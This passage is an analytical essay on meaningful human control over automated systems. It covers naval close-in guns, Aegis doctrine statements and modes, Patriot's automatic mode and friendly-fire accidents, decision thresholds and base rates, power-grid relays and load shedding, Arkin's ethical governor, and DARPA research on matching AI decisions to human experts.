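If a ship's Phalanx gun is in automatic mode and a missile appears six seconds away, nobody can stop the gun in time, but neither condition requires that anyone can. The captain wants the gun to destroy missiles and spare everything else, but it checks only how an object moves. On an empty stretch of sea, only a missile is likely to pass that check, so the gun tracks the captain's reasons well. With friendly aircraft or chaff nearby, it is more like the wolf classifier, because it relies on features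 that usually go with a threat but can occur without one.

Control over the gun therefore depends partly on its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if the road separates it from them.

Tracing works if the captain who selected automatic mode knows that the gun cannot recognise a friendly aircraft and accepts responsibility for what it hits. It fails if the captain wrongly believes that the gun checks for friendly aircraft, and nobody else both understands the limit and expects to be held responsible. Knowing a weapon's limits is more demanding when the weapon is more complex. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether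 staff could switch it off at once.

The account is weakest when circumstances change after the captain's decision. If an allied jet arrives an hour later, the captain has a new reason to hold fire, but the gun keeps applying the same checks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also don't specify how well a system must track human reasons, asking only for a reasonable threshold, so two people could accept both conditions and still disagree about whether the same gun meets them. The conditions don't guarantee good conduct either, because a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both.

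Asaro demands a human decision before each attack on people, and he would reject the gun if that demand also covered missiles. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues instead that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but they doubt that following a procedure proves that commanders understand the machine. Their middle position is the most convincing for a gun that fires at missiles, because a captain's last-second approval would add little if there were no time to check anything.

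### The rule that machines make no moral decisions

Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO set a stricter rule, under which people must make every moral decision, meaning every decision that affects human values. A machine may still carry out a decision that people have already made, as a guided torpedo does when it hits its target. They find it harder to classify a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, or an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. These cases depend on how much freedom the machine has to interpret its orders, and they leave experts to judge that.

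Phalanx is closer to the torpedo, because its speed limits leave little to interpret. A gun set to shoot whatever a learned model identifies as a "threat" would probably break the rule, even if it made fewer mistakes. This is the main difference between the rule and tracking. If the model were better than the speed limits at telling missiles from aircraft, it would track the captain's reasons better, but the limits would still be preferable under the stricter rule because a person set them.

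The stricter rule is more practical because written limits are easier to inspect than learned models. But restricting the machine's freedom does not by itself make a weapon acceptable. A landmine interprets nothing, and it kills whoever steps on it. Sparrow objects to anti-personnel mines partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. A rule about interpretation therefore has to be combined with limits on who might be nearby.

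### Deciding and signing in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders record their decisions before deployment in an "advance control directive". The idea comes from medicine, where patients can sign an advance care directive saying which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. A commander would work through possible events with lawyers, engineers and other experts, using simulations that slow fast events enough for people to reason about them. The directive would describe the system and its vulnerabilities, the missions and conditions the commander has authorised, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It would also specify the records needed for a later review.

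In Devitt's account, a signature makes a commander responsible only if the commander is free to decide, well informed and capable of the task. A commander who received only some of the facts is not well informed, like a patient whose doctor left out a treatment's side effects.

Devitt reports that care directives have been of some use, for example to patients with dementia, but that a wealth of evidence finds no link to the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and it is hard to discuss every situation that might arise. She answers that engineers can limit a machine to a few functions, and that a machine will not depart from what was agreed. But this reliability does not solve the problem of unforeseen situations and may make it worse. A gun will apply the rule even in a case nobody foresaw, while a doctor can notice that a patient never imagined this particular illness. The analogy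 is also weak because a commander, unlike a patient, accepts risks largely on behalf of other people, who have not consented.

Suppose a captain signs a directive that, for two hours and in an area closed to friendly aircraft, allows automatic fire at any inbound object flying faster than 200 metres a second. A type of missile the captain has never heard of then attacks the ship. The directive covers this case, because the captain authorised fire at a class of targets and the reason for doing so applies to the new missile.

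Now suppose a damaged allied jet enters the closed area and heads for the ship at 250 metres a second. The jet falls within the directive's wording but outside its purpose. The captain did not decide to shoot down an ally, but must answer for accepting that risk, knowing that the gun could not tell an ally from a threat. How much blame they deserve depends on how likely such a flight was and how serious the missile threat was. If a software fault instead makes the gun fire at a fishing boat that is moving away, the directive did not authorise the shot, and the inquiry should turn to the people who built and tested the gun.

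Someone who agrees in advance to let a machine decide can be answerable for a case they did not foresee, but critics of delegation are right that this consent does not replace a judgement about that case. This matters most when someone's life is at stake and there would have been time to ask a person.

### Criteria for a decision to delegate

These arguments suggest five things to check before delegating a decision. The first is whether the system targets objects or people, which matters for dignity and distinction. The second is how ambiguous the scene is, and the third is how large an area the system covers and for how long, since surroundings change. Both affect tracking. The fourth is whether anyone can undo the action, which affects how much harm a mistake does. The fifth is how much harm doing nothing would cause while the system waits for a person.

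| Criterion | Naval gun against missiles | Anti-personnel sentry gun | Power relay opening a breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | An object, though people may be in it by mistake | People | Electrical equipment |
| Area and duration | A few miles around the ship, for hours | A fixed strip, perhaps for months | One part of the grid, for years |
| Ambiguity | Low on an empty sea, high near friendly aircraft | High | Usually low |
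| Can anyone undo it? | No | No | Usually, by closing the breaker |
| Harm of waiting for a person | The missile may hit the ship | Often small, because people move slowly | Damaged equipment, possibly a wider blackout |
| Reasonable decision | Delegate for limited periods | Keep a person in the loop | Delegate |

A rough calculation, with invented figures, shows how much area and duration matter. Suppose a friendly aircraft comes within the naval gun's reach once every ten hours on average, and the gun would wrongly fire at one in 100 of them. In two hours of automatic mode, the gun would make an average of 0.002 wrong attacks, or one in every 500 such periods. A sentry gun with the same error rate, on a strip that 20 harmless people enter each day, would shoot about six of them in a month, which is 3,000 times as many wrong attacks as the naval gun would make in its two hours.

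The captain has to compare the naval gun's 0.002 wrong attacks with the harm of leaving it in standby. If the chance of a missile attack in those two hours is 1 in 50, and automatic mode raises the chance of stopping the missile from 50 to 90 per cent, it prevents 0.008 hits, or four for every wrong attack. In quieter waters, where the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, there would be 50 wrong attacks for every hit prevented, so the captain should leave the gun in standby. This calculation gives every mistake equal weight, so the case for automatic fire would need to be far stronger near an airliner route.

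Whether a gun may fire automatically can depend on its target. A small boat travelling at 20 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover two kilometres, which gives an officer time to look and decide. The people aboard may be attackers or fishermen. Permission to fire automatically at missiles should therefore not extend to boats.

The case for automatic fire is weakest for the sentry gun. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second needs 200 seconds to cross a 300-metre strip, and someone running at 5 metres a second still needs a minute. The gun can detect and follow that person while a guard decides whether to fire. Even in a closed military zone, where anyone who enters is probably an enemy, defectors and surrendering soldiers may cross the strip, and a rule to shoot anyone in it would kill them just as Sparrow's imaginary aircraft did. A mass assault, or an enemy who jams the link to the guard,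 would strengthen the case for automatic fire. Even then, walls and a wider strip can give people more time without handing over the decision to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross goes further and wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

A relay operates for years, but it watches one part of the grid and its measurements have a fairly narrow meaning. Waiting for a person would defeat its purpose. Opening a breaker can still cause irreversible harm, such as the death of a hospital patient whose ventilator loses power. Backup power at the hospital protects against this better than a human approval step would. Closing the breaker again is a separate decision, because a broken wire may be lying on the ground near people. When there is reason to suspect this, waiting usually just prolongs the power cut, so an engineer can take a few minutes to check.

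## Setting the rules before the event

A captain who decides to let a weapon fire by itself must translate that decision into settings. An officer can act on an order such as "destroy missiles and spare everything else", but a combat computer needs values for speed, height and distance, and a mode that determines whether it waits for a person. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that militaries should build the commander's intent into the software before an operation, because stopping for approval slows the machine and gives the person few options anyway. The argument is convincing for the fastest attacks, but this approach also means that nobody can correct a badly chosen setting once the attack has begun.

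### Writing a doctrine statement

Aegis is the combat system that links the radar, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers. It can attack aircraft and missiles long before they come within reach of a close-in gun. Crews control its automatic functions through doctrine statements, which are rules they enter in advance to set which tracks (objects the radar is following) the system may engage and under what conditions. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, describes these statements as if-then rules. They can test where a track is, how it is moving, how close to the ship it will pass, whether it gives a friendly reply to a coded radio signal, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater.

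Navies do not publish their real doctrine statements. An invented one, for a destroyer that expects low-flying missiles from a hostile coast to the west, might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Air tracks only | Leaves boats to the crew |
| Zone | Within 30 km, on bearings from 240 to 300 degrees | Covers the direction of the hostile coast |
| Movement | Approaching faster than 200 metres a second, below 100 metres, on course to pass within 2 km | Leaves out airliners at cruising height and helicopters |
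| Identification | No friendly reply, and not on the crew's list of known friendly flights | Spares aircraft that identify themselves |
| Time limit | Two hours, unless the captain renews it | Stops the rule from outlasting the reasons for it |
| Response | Fire unless a person stops it | Allows for a very short decision window |

Each condition protects some harmless objects but also gives a real missile a way past the rule. For example, a missile that loops round and arrives from the south is outside the zone. The captain could close that gap by extending the zone to every bearing, but it would then include aircraft returning to a friendly carrier in the east.

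The identification check is much better at showing that an aircraft is friendly than that it is hostile. A friendly reply is good evidence, but an aircraft may fail to reply only because its radio has failed. The way an aircraft flies also helps a little. In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who then ran the Aegis missile defence programme, points out that two aircraft flying close together away from any airport are probably military, as is one that turns very sharply. But a military aircraft may belong to an ally, or to a country with no intention of attacking.

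Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, draws on interviews with Galluch, a captain who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage, to describe how a crew prepares its statements. The officers and senior sailors who work on Aegis start months before the ship deploys, using intelligence about the region, and the ship's captain approves the result. They sort the statements into packages, some for ordinary conditions, when the crew has time to consider each threat, and others for saturation, when too many threats arrive at once. One button can activate a whole saturation package.

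When the ship reaches its destination, the crew tests the statements on the real traffic there. A keyed switch, the Fire Inhibit Switch, stays off during the test so that no electrical signal can launch a missile. If one of them would have fired at a passing aircraft, the crew finds out without hurting anyone. Operators of relays and security software can do the same by running a new rule on live data with its output disconnected. However, the test covers only the traffic present at the time, which probably won't include a damaged ally or an unusual missile.

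Rules that work individually can also fail in combination. Suppose one statement holds fire on any aircraft that gives a friendly reply, while another permits fire at anything low and fast. Whether the system fires on a low, fast ally that gives a friendly reply depends on which statement takes priority. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, interviewed Aegis operators and found that they distrusted the automatic functions partly because they did not understand how the statements interacted. Galluch's crews tested how their statements overlapped before they needed to use them. A sensible convention is to have any instruction to hold fire override every permission to shoot, and to have the crew test that override as well.

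A doctrine statement is narrower than Devitt's advance control directive because it contains only the conditions for firing, not the commander's reasons for accepting the risk.

### Who has to press the button

The same doctrine statement has very different consequences depending on the mode. According to Scharre, Aegis has four settings for engagements:

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
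|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the tracks | Directs each engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of how to hit the target | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Does more of the preparation | Takes a deliberate step before firing |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the conditions | Watches, and can stop the engagement |

Public accounts disagree about whether the third setting can fire without a person. Scharre writes that a person must still act before an Auto SM shot, whereas Druggan told CSIS that the "auto" setting can fire by itself in some cases. The difference may come from changes between versions of Aegis or from loose wording in an interview. Either way, a captain cannot rely on a mode's name and needs to know exactly which action releases the missile.

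Crews can use different settings for different threats at the same time. For example, they might require a person's approval to fire at aircraft but let the computer fire at cruise missiles without it.

Galluch's team demonstrated the settings to Scharre in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half, and Auto-Special launched within a few seconds. A rehearsed crew could therefore fire manually at a single slow missile within the 67-second window calculated earlier. But the sailors in the simulator knew that a hostile track was coming and had nothing else to do. Galluch said that manual control works for one or two missiles, but that a watch of ten or twelve people can miss things when it is also handling helicopters and a gun battle.

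During the demonstration, the crew kept the Fire Inhibit Switch off until Galluch ordered it on, and turned it off again after each launch. Montgomery argues that this puts a person back in the loop. That is true while the switch is off. But a sailor who turns it on with Auto-Special active is approving a period of firing rather than a particular shot, so the crew is then at most on the loop.

In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, a director at Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, says the system could in theory run fully autonomously and that crews choose how far to trust it. He expects them to rely on automation more and more because operators have little time to take part. Lockheed Martin benefits from selling automation, but his reasoning about time is sound for fast, low missiles, though not for a lone aircraft 100 km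 away.

Patriot, the US Army's mobile air and missile defence system, gives its crew fewer choices. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The US Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* confirms that the operator can override any automatic decision to engage. Another US Army manual lists a separate setting for identification, which can be automatic or manual. This matters because an operator in semi-automatic mode may be approving a shot at something that only the software has identified as an enemy.

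Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, criticises its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* for being almost all or nothing. He found few points at which operators could influence its choices while it ran. Scharre adds that designers had written Patriot's rules years before the 2003 Iraq war, so the rules expressed the designers' intentions and crews did not always understand them. On an Aegis ship, by contrast, the captain approves the ship's own rules, and only the captain or a senior watch officer authorised by the captain in writing may activate them. This makes accountability much clearer, because it is easier to hold people to rules they approved and activated themselves.

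### How sure is sure enough?

A machine or a person who must act on uncertain evidence can make two mistakes. A false alarm means acting when there was no threat, and a miss means failing to act when there was one. Let p be the probability that a track is a real threat, and let C_false and C_miss be the costs of the two mistakes. If correct actions cost nothing, firing has an average cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding fire has an average cost of p × C_miss. Firing is better when it costs less, which happens when

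p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss, the system should act only when the estimated probability of a real threat is above 0.8. If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, that threshold falls to 0.2.

The harm from each kind of error can be measured in lives. If a miss kills 37 people, as on the Stark, and a false alarm kills 290, as on Flight 655, the threshold for firing is 290/327, or about 0.89. If the only friendly aircraft nearby is a fighter with a crew of two, the threshold is 2/39, or about 0.05. Assuming every life counts equally and a miss always leads to a hit as bad as the Stark's, the same captain would be right to demand near-certainty beside an airliner route and to fire on slight suspicion far from one.

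Whether every life should count equally is an ethical question. A navy that gave its own sailors twice the weight of airline passengers would lower the first threshold from 0.89 to 0.80, and the passengers would bear the extra risk. Simpson and Müller's objection to making civilians bear the danger applies to this change, even though it looks small. Some people would instead give the passengers more weight than the sailors, because the passengers never agreed to take part in a war.

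The people who decide how bad each mistake would be should have the authority to impose the consequences on others. For weapons, governments and senior commanders do this when they write rules of engagement, and captains choose settings within those rules. For power grids, regulators and network companies are responsible. Engineers can estimate how often each setting will cause each mistake, but their expertise does not qualify them to decide how many strangers to endanger to protect a crew. If nobody gives them an answer, they will still have to choose a value. For example, setting a program to act at 60 per cent certainty implies that a false alarm is one and a half times as bad as a miss, even if nobody intended that judgement.

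Public descriptions of Aegis include no such probability, only conditions such as speed and altitude. Those conditions still amount to a probability threshold. If the minimum speed is lowered from 200 to 100 metres a second, more harmless aircraft meet the rule, so the average track that meets it is less likely to be a missile.

In practice, even a correct action has a cost, because a ship carries a limited number of interceptors. If C_correct is the cost of stopping a real threat, the threshold becomes C_false / (C_false + C_miss − C_correct). If a false alarm and a correct shot each have a cost of 1 and a miss has a cost of 4, including C_correct raises the threshold from 0.20 to 0.25. A crew that is running out of missiles should require a higher probability that a threat is real before firing.

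### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose one track in 1,000 is hostile, and the detector flags 99 per cent of hostile tracks and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 tracks, it would flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged tracks, or about 9 per cent, would be hostile.

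The chance that a flagged track is an enemy depends on the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile, so it can differ from 99 per cent even when the software is "99 per cent accurate". The table compares the same software at different base rates.

| Hostile tracks | Chance that a flagged track is hostile | Fire if the threshold is 0.2? | Fire if the threshold is 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
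| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | No | No |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | Yes | No |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | Yes | Yes |

In peacetime, when at most one track in 1,000 is hostile, this software should not fire on its flag alone, even if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. In a heavy attack that clears the sky of other traffic, it should, even if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. The radar is the same in both cases, so a test report that gives only the two error rates does not contain enough information to choose a mode.

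The 2003 Iraq war is a rough real example. Allied aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties and Patriot batteries shot down two of them, though many of those flights would never have come near a Patriot battery. But Hawley counts the same two accidents among just 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed the accidents in general on the difficulty of tracking one incoming missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft. That difficulty is essentially the base-rate problem.

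A second test can make the identification of hostile tracks much more reliable. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its mistakes are unrelated, it would flag about 98 of the 99 hostile tracks and 10 of the 999 harmless ones. A track that both tests flag is therefore about 91 per cent likely to be hostile. However, requiring both tests to agree means missing about two threats in every 100 instead of one, and the second test may take extra time. The gain also largely disappears if both tests depend on the same radar, because interference that causes an error in one may cause the same error in the other.

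Crews cannot measure the base rate before an attack, so they estimate it from intelligence, recent incidents and local traffic. An enemy can make that estimate wrong by attacking without warning. The United States was not at war with Iraq when Iraqi missiles hit the USS Stark. Montgomery warns of this danger with a fictional scenario in which the destroyer USS Nitze sails close to a Chinese-held reef with Aegis set to wait for permission, as is normal in peacetime. Supersonic missiles hit the ship within seconds of the alarm. The scenario is not evidence of how likely such an attack is, but the peacetime setting that protects airliners would leave a crew exposed to one.

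Galluch would sail for months with no doctrine statement active, but kept tested ones ready. Activating one takes seconds, which is quick enough if tension builds over hours or a distant sensor reports a launch. It may be too slow when the decision window is six seconds, so the captain has to change the settings in response to a warning rather than wait for the missile. Ships in a dangerous strait can also use a middle setting that limits automatic fire to one narrow sector and one type of missile.

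Captains must relax the settings again when the danger passes, which is harder to remember than switching on a defence when they feel threatened. A time limit deals with this by making the captain decide again, ideally after considering whether the traffic or the threat has changed since the last decision.

### Deciding whose power goes off

Engineers who protect power grids also turn intentions into settings. They want a fault to cut off as few customers as possible, so they coordinate the relays along a line. The relay nearest the fault should act first, and the next one back towards the power station should wait and act only if the first one fails.

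Many overcurrent relays use a standard curve to decide how long to wait:

time in seconds = k × 0.14 / ((I / Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here I is the measured current, the relay starts timing when I exceeds Is, and k is a multiplier the engineer chooses. Suppose a fault raises the current to ten times Is. A relay with k set to 0.1 operates after 0.30 seconds. A second relay further back, with k set to 0.2, operates after 0.59 seconds. The first breaker then has 0.29 seconds to clear the fault before the second one disconnects a larger area. A longer gap would make unnecessary power cuts rarer but let the fault last longer when the first breaker sticks. Engineers have to recalculate these settings when a new generator changes the currents that the relays measure.

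The ethical choice is more obvious in automatic load shedding. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down under the extra load and the grid's frequency falls. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole grid can collapse. Relays prevent this by cutting off blocks of customers when the frequency drops to preset levels.

The frequency initially falls at f × s / (2H), where f is the normal frequency, s is the missing share of the power, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply the full load. On a 50-hertz grid with 10 per cent of its power missing and an H of four seconds, it falls by 0.625 hertz a second. If nothing else slowed the fall, it would reach 48.8 hertz in about 1.9 seconds. That is too little time to discuss which towns should lose power, so network companies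 list them in advance.

When a fall in frequency cut off about a million customers in August 2019, Britain's Grid Code, the technical rulebook for its transmission system, had nine stages for disconnecting demand in England and Wales. Relays were to disconnect 5 per cent of demand at 48.8 hertz and further blocks at lower frequencies, up to a total of 60 per cent at 47.8 hertz. The code set the size of each block, but network companies had to choose which substations to disconnect, and therefore which customers would lose power.

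California has an explicit rule about whom to spare in rotating power cuts, the planned cuts that operators order when supply runs short. Its Public Utilities Commission exempts "essential" customers, including:

- hospitals and skilled nursing homes
- fire, police and prison services
- air and sea traffic control
- broadcasters that carry emergency messages
- facilities that keep the electricity system itself running, including its fuel supply

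The exemptions on the list favour places where a sudden loss of power could kill people, and places that other people need to stay safe or restore power. The list does not rank these places, for example by putting hospitals above fire stations. Large customers can also earn an exemption by agreeing to reduce the load on their circuit when asked.

The rule has some odd results because utilities switch whole circuits. A shop that shares a circuit with a hospital keeps its power. Someone who depends on a ventilator at home generally gets no exemption, although losing power could be as dangerous for them as for a hospital patient. To exempt every such home, a utility would have to exempt a large share of its circuits, and the remaining customers would lose power more often. That may justify the rule, but only if somebody makes sure these people have batteries or a place to go. Hospitals need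 backup power too, since the exemption doesn't protect them from ordinary faults or guarantee that automatic relays won't disconnect them.

The threshold formula treats the harm from cutting power as a single number, so it doesn't account for how that harm is shared. That depends on which districts the list puts first. When a shortage lasts for hours, rotating the cuts spreads the burden. Automatic relays usually act too fast for rotation, so the same districts will lose power first each time unless the network company changes the list.

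An incomplete list of critical facilities can make a power shortage worse. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, utilities cut power to gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations. Planners also have to keep the circuits for manual cuts separate from those on automatic relays as far as they can. If operators have already disconnected a circuit by hand, its relay has no load left to disconnect when the frequency falls.

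### Patriot's inheritance from Safeguard

Well-made rules can still fail in a setting they were not designed for. Hawley once asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the logic for the system's automatic mode came from. The engineer said his company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down long-range nuclear missiles, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. This history rests on one engineer's remark, as Hawley reports it. Hawley's case that the automatic mode was wrong for Patriot rests on other evidence, including studies of Patriot that he worked on before it entered service.

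Safeguard was designed so that its operators gave permission to start and the computer then controlled most of the battle. Hawley considers this reasonable for a system meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The base rate would have been high, because there would have been few harmless objects among the warheads. The threshold could also be low, because missing a nuclear warhead would have been much worse than wasting an interceptor.

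Patriot works lower down, where airliners, allied jets and enemy aircraft share the sky. Most tracks there are harmless on most days, and a false alarm can kill an aircrew or a planeload of passengers. The lower base rate of threats and the greater harm from false alarms therefore both called for more caution. Hawley describes the inherited rules as "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

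The Army knew about the problem when Patriot entered service in 1984, and its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was already available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. From 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley writes that its apparent success made the Army confident enough to begin relying on it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. He wrote a paper warning about this in 1992, but it had no effect, and Patriot's friendly-fire accidents happened 11 years later.

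The Army failed partly by copying old software and partly by relying on a written instruction to restrict a dangerous option. That instruction stopped being effective once the option had proved useful against a different target. Success against Scuds showed that automatic fire could be worthwhile against ballistic missiles, but it gave almost no information about how the rules would apply to friendly aircraft in crowded airspace, a situation Safeguard had never had to handle.

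According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board also concluded that the Patriots in Iraq had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a bigger part in choosing targets. Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because people could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles without it. If a crew can limit automatic fire to tracks that behave like ballistic missiles and require approval for everything else, it has less need to choose between the two dangers. This still depends on the software distinguishing missiles from aircraft, so engineers who reuse the software in new airspace have to measure its errors again there.

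## Building ethical judgement into software

Doctrine statements, as publicly described, contain nothing about hospitals, surrender or how many bystanders a shot may kill, because officers are supposed to consider those things when they choose the settings. Some researchers want software to take them into account during the event as well. They have tried writing the rules of war as code and building software that imitates people whose judgement others trust.

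### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology used US Army funding to build a prototype of his proposed ethical governor for armed robots. The name comes from the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The governor sits between the program that chooses an action and the hardware that carries it out. It examines only proposals to use lethal force, which it can allow, modify or block.

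Each rule in the governor is a short record with a condition that the computer can test. One rule, for example, forbids an attack if the target is close to a cultural landmark. Rules from the laws of war stay in a long-term memory, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. Rules for a particular mission go into a separate short-term memory. One part of the governor turns maps and sensor data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone". The governor then works through the proposal:

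1. It checks that someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and that the sensors have identified the target with enough certainty. Officers set the minimum certainty before the mission, and could derive it from the threshold formula.
2. It tests every active prohibition, and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
3. It looks for a mission rule that requires the attack, and blocks the attack if there is none.
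4. It takes the most effective weapon available and searches for the release position that would do the least harm without breaking a prohibition.
5. It compares that harm with the target's military importance on a scale from 1 to 5. If the harm is too great, it tries a less effective weapon, and it blocks the attack if no weapon is left.

After blocking an attack, the robot resumes its mission, and the governor reports which rule was responsible.

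In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No rule forbids attacking the convoy, and a mission rule requires it. The governor starts with a 500-pound bomb, which has an assumed 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy. It rejects release positions where the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It then finds one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The target's importance is 2, which permits a "low" level of harm to bystanders, so the governor approves the bomb.

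In another simulation the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, and the governor blocks the attack.

### Judgements hidden in the inputs

The governor's logic is simple only because another program has already made the hard judgements, such as whether the people in the convoy are combatants. If that program mislabels 2 in every 100 civilian convoys as combatants, the governor will approve attacks on both, even if its rules are flawless, unless those rules forbid the attack because of something else nearby. A monitor that enforces physical limits, such as a maximum speed, can measure what it needs directly, but no sensor measures whether someone is a civilian.

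The convoy example contains several such judgements. Someone rated the convoy's importance as 2. If they had chosen 1, the governor would have forbidden any harm to bystanders and rejected that release position. Someone also decided that the possible deaths in the taxi counted as "low" harm.

Even the order in which the governor evaluates weapons has moral consequences. The drone also carried four Hellfire missiles, which in the simulation endangered bystanders within only 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. Each missile had a 20 per cent chance of success, so if the shots were independent, firing all four would have given about a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. The missiles would probably have spared the taxi, but the governor never evaluated them because it moves to a less effective weapon only when the harm from the current one is unacceptable. By setting that order,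 a programmer decided that a better chance of destroying the convoy justified some risk to the people in the taxi.

The funeral example has a different weakness, because the rule that stopped the attack protects landmarks rather than mourners and would not have covered the same funeral in an open field. The governor reached a good answer by relying on something that tends to accompany the real reason not to attack, much as the classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

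Arkin and his colleagues acknowledge that accurate identification is a major assumption. They believe it will eventually be possible, and they designed the governor to use it once it is. If an identification is too uncertain, the robot can try to get a better view instead of firing. They also want people to take responsibility for the inputs. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program that advises people about their responsibility before a mission.

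Arkin's other reply is that the software need not be perfect and should be compared with soldiers. Lecture slides from Tufts University quote him as saying that he does not expect an unmanned system to be perfectly ethical in battle. His publisher, Routledge, claims in its summary of his book that the first steps towards robots that behave more ethically than soldiers are within reach.

Comparing machines with soldiers is the right test, but it requires evidence about how often each makes mistakes in similar situations. Simulations with invented weapon data show only that the code follows its rules. The governor is most convincing where its inputs are reliable, as with the position of a known hospital. It would not have helped the captain whose gun might shoot at a damaged allied jet, because a rule against attacking allies has no effect if the gun cannot recognise them. It is also unclear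 whether anyone plans to use the governor. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers who finish a project for the Defense Department "get little or no feedback".

### Imitating people whom others trust

Written rules are also of limited use when competent people disagree. DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's research agency, gave the example of two experienced commanders who make different choices in the same situation. Since neither choice is clearly wrong, nobody can test software by counting its correct answers. The agency's In the Moment programme instead studies whether people are more willing to hand a decision to software that decides as they would. It has focused mainly on battlefield triage, or deciding which casualties to treat first.

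In 2023, DARPA chose Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology to measure how people make these decisions, and Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build software that matches them (DARPA, 2023). They work with "decision-maker attributes", the factors other than skill that shape an expert's choices. Examples in DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) are a person's values, how much information they want and how they handle uncertainty. The agency has no agreed list and wants researchers to find attributes that predict trust.

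*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) shows how to test for attributes that influence decisions. The researchers drew on earlier studies and interviews with triage experts to choose six: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for current patients, moral desert (favouring people who seem to deserve help) and utilitarianism. They then wrote scenarios in which each answer reflects a high or low level of an attribute. Under the simplest scoring method, a medic who chose the cautious answer in eight of ten scenarios about risk would score 0.8 for risk aversion.

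Software can then look for the option closest to a person's scores. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a method in which a language model scores each option once on every attribute, and a distance calculation finds the best match for any target set of scores. Suppose a medic scores 0.9 for moral desert and 0.2 for risk aversion. If the model gives one option scores of 0.1 and 0.3, and another 0.8 and 0.3, their distances from the medic's scores are about 0.81 and 0.14, so the software picks the second. If the medic instead scored 0.1 for moral desert, it would pick the first. The options don't need to be scored again for each person, which matters because six attributes with seven levels each allow 117,649 different targets.

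### What language models do with such targets

Language models can follow these targets, and changing the instruction can reverse a decision. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more severely. A model given no target chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When its prompt called for high moral desert, it chose the other person and cited that person's greater "moral merit".

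This flexibility is useful if the target is acceptable, but nothing in the method ensures that it is. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, so a military medic should not use a high moral-desert setting. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses the same six attributes and treats the high and low versions as 12 "target biases", including low fairness. Matching software to a person therefore reproduces that person's faults as well as their judgement. Someone has to decide which profiles are lawful before anyone uses them, and a prompt that can change who receives treatment needs at least as much protection as the governor's two-key rules.

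These studies measure whether a model chooses the option that fits a target, but not how well it would choose under a deadline, with incomplete sensor data or while an enemy is trying to mislead it. Good results on written triage cases are therefore weak evidence for using the same model in a missile defence system.

### Does similarity earn trust?

DARPA treats delegation as the sign of trust. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a plan to measure the match between a person and a program with a numerical alignment score, which would help people decide how much to trust the program.

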